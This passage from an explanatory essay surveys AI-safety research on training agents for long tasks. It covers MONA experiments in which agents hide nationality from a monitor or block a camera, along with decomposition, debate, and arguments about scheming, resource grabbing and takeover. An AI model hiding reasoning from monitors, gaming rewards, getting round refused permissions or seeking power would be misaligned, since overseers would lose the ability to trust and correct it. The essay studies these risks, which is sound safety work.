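The MONA agent scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor almost never flagged its summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly, by describing some applicants more favourably than others. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same.

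In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that the ordinary agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. This showed that the monitor had not taught the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. A developer therefore can't prevent hidden reasoning simply by leaving the monitor out of the training reward.

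These experiments show that the mechanism works in language models, but they provide little evidence about long tasks. Both tasks had only two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack, and the researchers designed them to encourage such a hack. They also tested a third environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude and MONA to prevent it, but neither method led to stable collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive.

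### Looking M steps ahead

A trainer can choose a point between the two extremes by letting rewards count for M steps and then relying on approval. Counting so that M = 1 gives MONA, the agent maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + Aₜ₊ₘ₋₁

Unlike a low discount factor, this counts nearby rewards almost fully and those beyond the limit not at all.

In the worked gridworld example, the hack becomes attractive at M = 15. At M = 14, the agent's calculation includes only the first box, so the hack is worth at most 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, while the honest route is worth 0.92. The approval at the end can't raise the hack's value, because an honest policy has nothing left to gain once a box is in the hole. At M = 15, the calculation also includes the second box, and the hack's value rises to 1.85. In the real experiment, the agent and boxes started in random places, so the share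 of hacking rose with M instead of jumping at one value.

Longer horizons can make up for a poor overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. They also found that the agent could safely look further ahead when it took more boxes to block the camera. A real trainer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so this helps only if they guess that number cautiously.

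The theory is more complicated than the gridworld results suggest. When M is above 1, the return from the agent's present choice depends on its later choices, which are shaped by later rewards. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the total reward. In one constructed problem, the one-step agent earns 91 and the two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps leads to a bad result on the third. For the same reason, an agent with a short horizon can happen upon a hack longer than its horizon. The team considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, which seems right, since schemes that fool people over many steps are rarely found by chance.

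### Where the approval comes from

MONA's safety depends on how the overseer arrives at Aₜ. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options on a scale, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself, and asks whether the action helps | The agent can only follow plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next | The overseer has to understand why the action helps |
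| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator, and judges the result | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't represent |
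| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and uses the actual rewards | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments.

They also tested a setup further down the scale, in which a frozen copy of the model read each summary in the loan task and made the decision. They used the result of that decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions, even though the agent couldn't coordinate with its own future self because the frozen model took the second step. Optimisation was still myopic in this run, but the hacking came back because the approval depended on outcomes.

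Heath tested more points on the scale by replacing the exact approval in the gridworld with noisy, distorted and learned versions. The best learned overseer led to no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it.

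The learned overseer also combined two predictions, the chance that behaviour is intended and the chance that it is a hack, so someone first had to label examples of the hack. Because MONA is most valuable when nobody can label such examples, a fairer test would train the overseer only on judgements of what seems useful.

### Foresight or hindsight

These results seem to contradict the earlier case for hindsight. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings misled customers, and that showing the judge a simulated outcome largely fixed this. But Farquhar's team found that hacking returned when the judge was shown an outcome.

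Both can be right, because they address different faults. Hindsight protects against an agent that misrepresents the future. A false claim about a television misleads the judge in a single step, but seeing the purchase disappoint the customer exposes it. Foresight protects against an agent that arranges a future which scores well for bad reasons. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded decisions based on nationality, so scoring by the result favored slanted summaries, which someone reading the summary had no particular reason to prefer.

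Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. They reason that people are more likely to see through one bad step than a long plan. The argument is plausible for a system that can plan better than its overseers, but weaker for a shopping assistant, which has few ways to tamper with whether a television works.

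A trainer could also leave outcomes out of the agent's reward but use them to teach the judge, who would study the results of old projects before rating new actions. This would weaken the agent's incentive to manipulate outcomes, since its own results wouldn't affect its rating. But if earlier agents had faked some of those results, the judge would learn to approve of the actions that produced them.

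### Does myopic training make anything safer?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that limiting how far ahead training looks mostly doesn't make AI safer, and that it makes training much harder. To train AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, developers only needed a rule that recognised a win. Ngo thinks it would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to judge the value of each move in advance. A trainer can also judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft. He accepts that plans lasting years or decades will need some feedback based on prediction, because waiting for the results would take too long.

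His second point is mathematical. Take any approval function M(s, a), and define an ordinary reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An ordinary agent that takes action a gets R now and can then expect at best max M(s′, a′), discounted by γ. The two maximum terms cancel, which leaves M(s, a). So the ordinary agent should choose exactly the same actions as the myopic one, and any danger in the one is present in the other.

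The proof is correct, but it supports less than it appears to. The subtracted term removes the agent's gain from reaching a state where the judge gives high ratings, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacking. Ordinary training on step scores has no such term, and developers who added it would be doing myopic training in a harder way. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, made the related point that with approval feedback the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and converting that feedback into a reward makes the agent work this out again. Ngo also noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process.

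Shah's main defence was that a small mistake in approval is unlikely to make a disastrous strategy the best one available, because the overseer would have to approve of the disastrous steps one after another. A small mistake in an ordinary reward can do this, as the second box shows on a small scale.

Ngo's strongest argument is that an agent could manipulate its supervisor through the supervisor's own predictions. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. The supervisor predicts the rest of the book in order to rate the first paragraph, reads the propaganda in that prediction, and is persuaded by it. The supervisor then rewards the first paragraph, which also reinforces the agent's habit of planning to persuade supervisors. A supervisor could avoid this by predicting in less detail, but Ngo argues that they then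 couldn't train an agent to do anything complicated, such as building a rocket in which every bolt has to fit.

The loan experiment with the frozen model partly supports him, because when the overseer works out in full what happens next, the agent can exploit it. Experiments would have to show whether some level of detail is enough to recognise a good plan but too little to transmit a manipulative one, and nobody has tested this on a task of any length. The rocket may be an easier case than Ngo suggests. An engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without foreseeing the finished rocket, although somebody has to write the specification first.

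Ngo also doubted that an agent would discover by accident how to tamper with its training. That doubt is still reasonable for the training code itself, but it is less convincing for the measurements that training relies on, since ordinary agents in all three main MONA environments found ways to influence those measurements.

### What it costs in ability

Another critic, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, accepts that the approach works as intended. If training never rewards an action for its real consequences, it doesn't strengthen a tendency to acquire money or influence in the real world. But Byrnes thinks the approach would severely limit what the system can do, perhaps so much that it couldn't accomplish anything significant.

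He compares the agent to a person who believes that the world will end whenever they send an email, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been the right thing to do. Such a person cares only how the email looks to the boss, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little whether the recipient replies.

The overseer may not know enough to judge the agent's actions. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature its factory tempers the steel for its bolts. The question may be essential or one of a thousand that lead nowhere. To tell which, the overseer would need to know much of what the agent has learned during the project. Byrnes expects this problem to be especially bad for actions meant to gather information. The agent would also lose the ability to take good actions for reasons people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's Move 37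 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players.

Farquhar and colleagues concede the point about Move 37, but prove that MONA can do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the approval equals the return that the expert could still get from the new state. At every step, the MONA agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. It can always copy the expert, so it does at least as well as the expert in every state, and better wherever the expert's move wasn't the best one.

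The proof assumes an overseer who knows exactly what each state is worth, and Byrnes objects that a real overseer won't. The agent can help by explaining its proposal, but this also gives it more ways to mislead the overseer. Overseers can spend more time on each judgement, but this makes training slower and more expensive. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead would help with questions that get quick answers, such as the one to the supplier.

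How much ability an agent loses under MONA depends on the quality of the measure used in ordinary training. In the programming task, the MONA agent wrote better code because the ordinary agent exploited a flawed measure. With a reliable measure, such as a program that checks proofs, ordinary training would probably produce the more capable agent. Farquhar's team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and advised improving monitoring first. They would use MONA when even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and monitoring can't be trusted to catch them all.

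Training chatbots on ratings of single answers is already close to MONA, since each answer is rewarded only according to its own rating. On long agent tasks, a developer using MONA would have to give up training earlier steps on the final results, which can contain information that no overseer has.

### A myopic signal can train an agent that plans

The method allows an agent to think ahead, just as language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent has good reason to predict the long-term effects of its actions, because the overseer's approval depends on which effects are likely.

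Byrnes worries that such an agent will come to care about the effects themselves. During training, an agent that wants the project to succeed and one that wants only approval would mostly choose the same actions, so they can't be told apart by their rewards. They might behave differently in a new situation, such as one where they could act without oversight, and a low rating afterwards could come too late. Carlsmith similarly argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning still make goals beyond the episode more likely.

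Myopic training removes one source of dangerous long-term behaviour, the reward for actions that set up a later payoff, but it leaves others. For example, agents may already have long-term aims from earlier training. Farquhar's team warns that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### How large a step should be

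MONA does not address single-step hacking, which can be serious. In the programming task, an agent could use the second step to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Whether this counts as one step depends on how the trainer defines a step, since the environment doesn't respond until the code is complete.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm in one step. A step might be an afternoon's work for a weak agent, but it might be less than a single long message for a very capable one, particularly if the model reasons for thousands of tokens before it acts.

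The drawback of small steps is that an overseer can easily check one line of a database design but can't tell from it whether the whole design will suit the shop. The trainer needs pieces that are small enough to judge and complete enough for the judgement to be informative about the whole task, and many long tasks aren't naturally divided into such pieces.

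## Splitting a long task into short ones that can be judged

Decomposition is the attempt to divide a long task into pieces of that kind. It usually goes like this:

1. A person or a model splits the task into parts.
2. An agent does each part, or splits it again if it is still too long.
3. A judge scores each part.
4. An agent combines the finished parts.
5. A judge scores the combination.

When a long task is split into parts that can be judged separately, the trainer gets a reward partway through, at steps 3 and 5 for example, without waiting for the consequences of the whole task. If a shop wants a new ordering system, the parts might be the database, the payment page and the stock alerts, and an engineer could review each in an afternoon.

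Each part must be meaningful on its own, or the judge has no standard to apply. The judge must also be able to score it soon, since a part whose flaws take two years to appear is no easier to train on than the whole task. Finally, parts that are good individually must combine into a good whole. Ought describes the basic problem as reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks", an approach known as factored cognition. That phrase covers the first two requirements but not the third, where most of the difficulties arise.

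### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns decomposition into a training scheme called iterated amplification. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model on the outcomes of such systems, but each new outcome takes ten years to observe.

In this scheme, a person, H, answers a question with help from several copies of the current model, X. To compare designs, for example, H might ask which costs less, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The copies answer the subquestions and H combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved X help H in the next round.

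At first X answers at random, so H has to answer questions without its help. X soon learns the simplest answers, H uses those to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns these answers too. If H asks five subquestions each time, then after six rounds X has learned to approximate the answer H would get from a tree with 15,625 small questions at the bottom, although nobody has worked through the whole tree.

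There is no outside measure of success. X learns what counts as a good answer from how H splits questions and weighs the results (for example, how much passenger delay H accepts for a given saving), so it will also learn H's mistakes.

The experiments used five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

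They expect that people can, because the help doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something better to imitate. This requirement is modest, but the scheme has to meet it at every level. X is always slightly less accurate than the team it imitates, and a question one level deeper depends on several of X's answers being right.

The finished model also answers in one go and may reason quite differently from the tree that trained it, so it may not follow the small, checkable steps used in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that partly addresses this by having the human-and-model team also inspect the model during training.

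### Summarising a book without reading it

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a real task with human judges. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three rounds. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some idea of the story so far.

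Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. For each summary, they considered only the text the model had received, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. Collecting the same data from people who had read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. Each summary was also a separate training episode, and no reward passed between episodes, so the training was myopic in the sense of the previous section.

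The researchers tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

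The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the subtasks. A labeller who sees only summaries can't tell that one of them is wrong, so mistakes pass up the tree. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that short passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A slow build-up of resentment can disappear from the final summary if each sign of it is too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Many of the final summaries read like lists of events.

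More training on the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on the opening part of the tree did about as well on full books as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. A skill learned on short pieces did carry over to whole books, which is encouraging, but the labellers' scores on the pieces still overstated the quality of the result.

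As a remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original book and use the lower-level summaries only as an aid. Their models' short context made this impractical. Later models can process a whole novel at once, so the lesson now applies to tasks still too large for a judge to take in, such as a year of a company's work.

### How small errors add up

If any mistake ruins the task, as in the proof discussed earlier, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps.

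Now suppose the agent makes three independent attempts at every step and goes with the majority. A step then comes out right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

Voting on the whole task doesn't have this effect. If the agent makes three complete attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, at least two succeed only 31% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting on each step can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

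### A million steps without a mistake

Even a majority of three isn't enough for a very long task. Over a million steps, the 99% agent would still have practically no chance. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead keep asking for new attempts until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and wrong attempts all give the same wrong answer, the step comes out right with probability

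1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a three-vote lead at every step gives about a 34% chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps without a mistake, and requiring a four-vote lead gives a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The pieces have to be small. Two attempts at a long piece seldom agree in every detail, so the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in a piece. By the researchers' formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would cost roughly 20,000 times as much if it handled 1,000 steps at a time instead of one.

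They tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that language models usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost never with many more. Six disks take at least 63 moves.

The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got about one move in 1,000 wrong. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since those were more often wrong. It accepted a move only when that move led by three votes. It made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

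The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so no agent had to work out what to do.
- A short list of disks and pegs describes the position completely, and nothing else in the history matters except the previous move.
- Every step has one right answer under the strategy, so a program can count matching votes.
- The steps are all of the same kind, and the error rate stayed about the same as the team added disks.

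Few real projects have any of these features. The result shows that language models can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that they can make one. Meyerson and colleagues likewise distinguish "execution" from "insight".

### When attempts fail together

The arithmetic assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that an agent never fails on 99 of the 100 steps but gets the remaining one right only 40% of the time. Its average reliability is 99.4%, higher than before. A single attempt at the task succeeds 40% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three attempts at each step lowers this to 35%, and a vote of 101 lowers it to about 2%. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that majority voting amplifies errors wherever the chance of a right answer is below one half.

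Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They again supplied the strategy and had the model make each move in isolation. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time. Most moves in Checkers Jumping were just as easy, but from 12 pieces a side, the model got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Making every move in isolation therefore failed beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, even though much the same method had completed a million moves on the Tower of Hanoi.

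Isolation also prevents recovery, because an agent that sees only the current position can't detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé therefore let the model look ahead when its votes disagree. It plays out eight moves from the current position and from the one before, and the system counts votes for the move that these sequences have in common. This gives the model a chance to detect a wrong move that causes trouble a few moves later. Looking ahead extended o4-mini's range to 13 pieces a side. A mistake on which all the votes agree would still get through, because the system looks ahead only when they disagree.

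Local checks predicted the final result in the Tower of Hanoi but not in Checkers Jumping. For the Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson's team measured error rates on a sample of moves and used them to choose the number of votes, and the full run succeeded. In Checkers Jumping, copies of the model could agree on a move that ruined the game. Both puzzles came with a plan, so these results don't show how well local checks work when an agent plans a project and delegates the parts itself.

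Using different models for the votes should help, and Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves were largely different for different models. Elsewhere the evidence is less encouraging:

- In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time. With independent errors, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but the observed figure was 83%.
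- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models. The majority was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, although at least one model was right on 98%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

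*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much the extra votes are worth. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, then n voters concentrate on an answer only as sharply as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ at 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. More votes still lead to the right answer eventually if the shared cause never pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. If it sometimes does, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many voters there are.

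For alignment, this means that voting among copies of a model corrects occasional random errors but not the model's consistent tendencies. If a model exaggerates test results by chance one time in 1,000, two other copies will outvote it, but if it exaggerates whenever a deadline is close, all three copies will do so together. A judge built from the same model may also fail to flag this.

### What only the whole has

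Some properties, such as security, don't belong to any single part of a task. In the earlier example, the shop's agent had a good reason for every step but still exposed customers' addresses to a supplier.

Strategy and maintainability are also hard to judge one short task at a time. Five agents might each write a sound plan for one department that relies on borrowing £50,000, when the shop can borrow only £50,000 in total. Code might pass every test in one round but make later rounds harder.

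The judge of the combined work is supposed to catch problems that appear only when the parts are combined, but that judge has to understand the whole system, which splitting the task was meant to avoid. A developer can instead turn a requirement for the whole system into a rule for every part, such as never saving customer data in a shared folder. A judge can check each part against that rule separately, but somebody has to foresee the problem first.

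Extreme decomposition has a similar trade-off. Meyerson and colleagues argue, plausibly, that agents with one tiny task each are easier to audit and sandbox, and less able to collude. But an agent that sees only one step can't notice that the whole project is doing harm, so preventing that harm depends more on whoever wrote the plan.

The plan may also have to change partway through, as when each fix to a program reveals a new problem. Iterated amplification allows for this to some extent, because the human sees each answer before asking the next question. But then the choice of each question also needs to be judged, and its value may not be clear until much later.

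Voting doesn't easily solve this. Not knowing the number of steps matters little, since the required lead grows so slowly, but good plans rarely match word for word, and votes for different wordings don't add up. *DIANOIA* reports the same problem with code, where voting among five attempts raised a model's score on a set of programming problems by only 2 percentage points. Meyerson's team has tried letting some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote for the best proposal. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that people already know how to split well.

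### Mistakes that nobody can locate

Splitting a task can also hide a mistake, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have studied this mainly in debate, a training method in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system, the defender, writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue about one line of that function, then about the library it calls, and finally about which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version quickly without reading the rest of the code. At each stage the defender splits a claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to attack, and the debate continues only on that one.

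This works only if the critic can find the false subclaim. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers and a dishonest defender claims that x is prime. The defender divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false. Both sides can use a fast test to learn that x isn't prime, but no known method would let either of them find the factor in a reasonable time. The critic has a one in ten chance of guessing the right range and then must guess again among ten smaller ranges, so the defender will almost certainly win even though both sides know the original claim is false.

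This is the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes, who described it in 2020. It can easily arise in long tasks, because a report on a year's work can rest on thousands of claims that each look fine.

In prover-estimator debate, the defender, now called the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains if the next stage supports this and loses if it doesn't. In the last round, a human judgement decides whether the prover was right.

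In the example, the estimator assigns a probability of 0 to x being prime, 1 to exactly one range containing a factor, and 0.9 to each range being empty. If the prover bets that a range's chance of being empty is higher than 0.9, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. It could profit only if it could locate the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do roughly this well against a dishonest prover, with computing effort that they call comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, two further conditions must hold. It has to be able to answer every subquestion in its own argument correctly, and the argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

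ρ × ε

If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each could add up to certainty that one of them is false. The protocol rejects a true answer that has no stable argument, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

The method takes more work as tasks get longer. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, while the last round can give a reward of up to 1. With a ρ of 4 and six levels, the guarantee is about 0.00006. The estimator must be precise enough that its errors don't outweigh this reward, so the work it needs grows quickly with depth and with the number of subclaims at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a reduction in work compared with writing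 out the full argument only when the decomposition is very stable.

The result is a theorem about idealised debaters. An earlier version had an error in its main proof, which the researchers traced to the definition of stability and corrected. The theorem is still the clearest account of when a judge can trust an argument without seeing all of it. It should apply to many careful conclusions from uncertain evidence, because they don't depend on any single piece of evidence, but often not to claims that software is secure, which one vulnerability can make false.

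Debate also ends with a claim that a person can settle now. For example, a person can read the shop's database design and confirm that it overwrites old addresses. But splitting the task won't let anyone confirm today that customers will still want same-day delivery in two years.

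## Does training on longer tasks teach longer-range goals?

When a long task can't be split into parts that anyone can judge, a developer can still train an agent on the whole task, as far as time allows. The agent may already have learned on short tasks to be honest and respect limits, but training on long tasks could erode those habits in four ways.

New training can overwrite old training because an agent's skills and habits depend on the same weights. Updates that make an agent better at month-long coding projects may also disturb its habit of admitting mistakes, even if admitting them never reduced its reward. The developer can mix the exercises that taught the habit into the new training, but short exercises may preserve it only on short tasks.

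Long tasks also reward persistence. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that succeeding at hard tasks such as novel science means achieving an outcome despite new and varied obstacles. An agent that succeeds at them has learned to find another way when a server is down or a file is missing. A refused permission blocks the work in much the same way, and getting around it earns the same reward unless the trainer notices.

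An early instruction can lose its influence as the context grows. Suppose the shop's owner starts a project by telling the agent never to email customers without approval. Hundreds of thousands of tokens later, that instruction is a tiny part of what the agent has read, and if the agent summarises its work as it goes, a summary may omit it. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives 50 summaries is only 36%. The agent's weights haven't changed, so repeating the instruction would fix much of the problem.

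Finally, the agent may learn a goal about what happens after the episode ends. This case is the hardest to detect, because such a goal could give the agent a reason to behave well throughout training and differently afterwards.

### When gathering resources starts to pay

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has developed the point about persistence furthest. The argument in Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

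1. On long and difficult tasks, gathering resources, misrepresenting information and getting round rules can all improve the result.
2. Overseers penalise the misconduct they see, but they miss some of it.
3. Misconduct that helps with the task and escapes notice earns the full reward, so training strengthens it.
4. Longer tasks increase the pressure, because resources are worth more to an agent that has longer to use them.

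Longer tasks give an agent more time to benefit from acquiring resources. Suppose an agent can spend a day acquiring extra computers that double its speed from then on. This is pointless on a 20-minute task and makes no difference on a two-day task. On a 30-day project, the agent gets 58 days' worth of work done instead of 30. The total is the same whether it asked for the computers or took them from another team.

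The argument depends mostly on overseers missing misconduct. Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 55%, and the agent gets no reward if caught. Breaking the rule then lowers the agent's expected reward if overseers catch more than about 9% of violations. Even if overseers easily exceed that rate on average, training still strengthens the kinds of violations they catch less often than that.

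Apollo also offers a toy model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, of how the habit of gaming overseers might spread. Gaming them may at first be harder to learn than doing the task properly, but an agent that has learned it in one training environment may learn it more easily in the next. With enough environments, a small initial tendency could come to dominate.

Scheming doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. Apollo defines scheming as the covert pursuit of unintended and misaligned goals, and an agent could do that entirely within a month-long project.

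### From human ratings to a takeover

A more ambitious argument, from 2022, does end in a takeover. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and other measures of performance. She assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training can produce a model able to do frontier science, and that the company takes only basic precautions. She then reasons:

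1. Training on many hard tasks makes Alex good at creative, long-range planning.
2. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and learns what its human raters tend to get wrong.
3. Because the raters make systematic mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty does. Training therefore favours doing whatever gets high ratings, which Cotra calls playing the training game.
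4. The company releases many copies of Alex. They do research faster than people can follow, and human control weakens.
5. Taking control now serves Alex better than continuing to please people, whether it wants reward or something else.

If people catch and penalise a failed attempt, Cotra expects Alex to become more patient.

The argument depends most on its final step. In Cotra's own set-up, training pushes Alex to maximise its discounted rewards up to the end of the current episode. An agent that wants only those rewards gains nothing from controlling its rewards after the episode ends, so it would attempt a takeover only if it could succeed and collect the reward before then. The argument therefore needs either a takeover quick enough to fit inside an episode or a motive that extends further into the future than the one training rewarded.

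Cotra also thinks that Alex might end up with a complicated set of drives, much as evolution left people with desires for companionship and prestige instead of a direct desire to have descendants. One of these drives could be a wish to help people, but many other goals would have led Alex to play the training game equally well, so the rewards would not have favored it over them. This is a good reason to doubt that Alex's goals would be benevolent, but a weak reason to expect them to be long-range. Cotra says that she isn't confident in the conclusion even under her three assumptions.

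### Goals without a time limit

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines scheming more narrowly than Apollo does, as performing well in training in order to gain power later. This requires a goal that extends beyond the episode, so it matters where the episode ends.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of that work, he distinguishes what a trainer happens to call an episode, such as one game of chess, from the "incentivized episode", the period after an action during which its consequences can still affect updates to the model. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

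By this definition, training never directly rewards an agent for caring about what happens after the episode, and can even penalise it for doing so. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends the time writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The model gets no reward for the letter, so training makes it less likely to write such letters.

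Goals that extend past the episode might still arise, because goals don't have time limits by default. A model that learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes might learn "get coins in the next ten minutes" or "get coins, ever". Both goals lead to the same reward if the model never has to give up coins now to get more later. A model with the second goal might then come to understand its training, realise that the trainer will change its goal if it performs badly, and perform well to protect the goal until it can pursue it freely. The crucial step is acquiring a goal without a time limit and keeping it even though it brings no extra reward.

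Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-range goal because having that goal leads to good performance. He is doubtful, since training changes a network through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve performance. By analogy, no tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devoted to the distant future.

A trainer can test for the unlimited goal by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it for accepting. But Carlsmith notes that this works reliably only before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with the unlimited goal may refuse the offer to look harmless. Apollo reports that recent models routinely reason about the purpose and context of their tasks, so much of the opportunity to use this test may already have passed.

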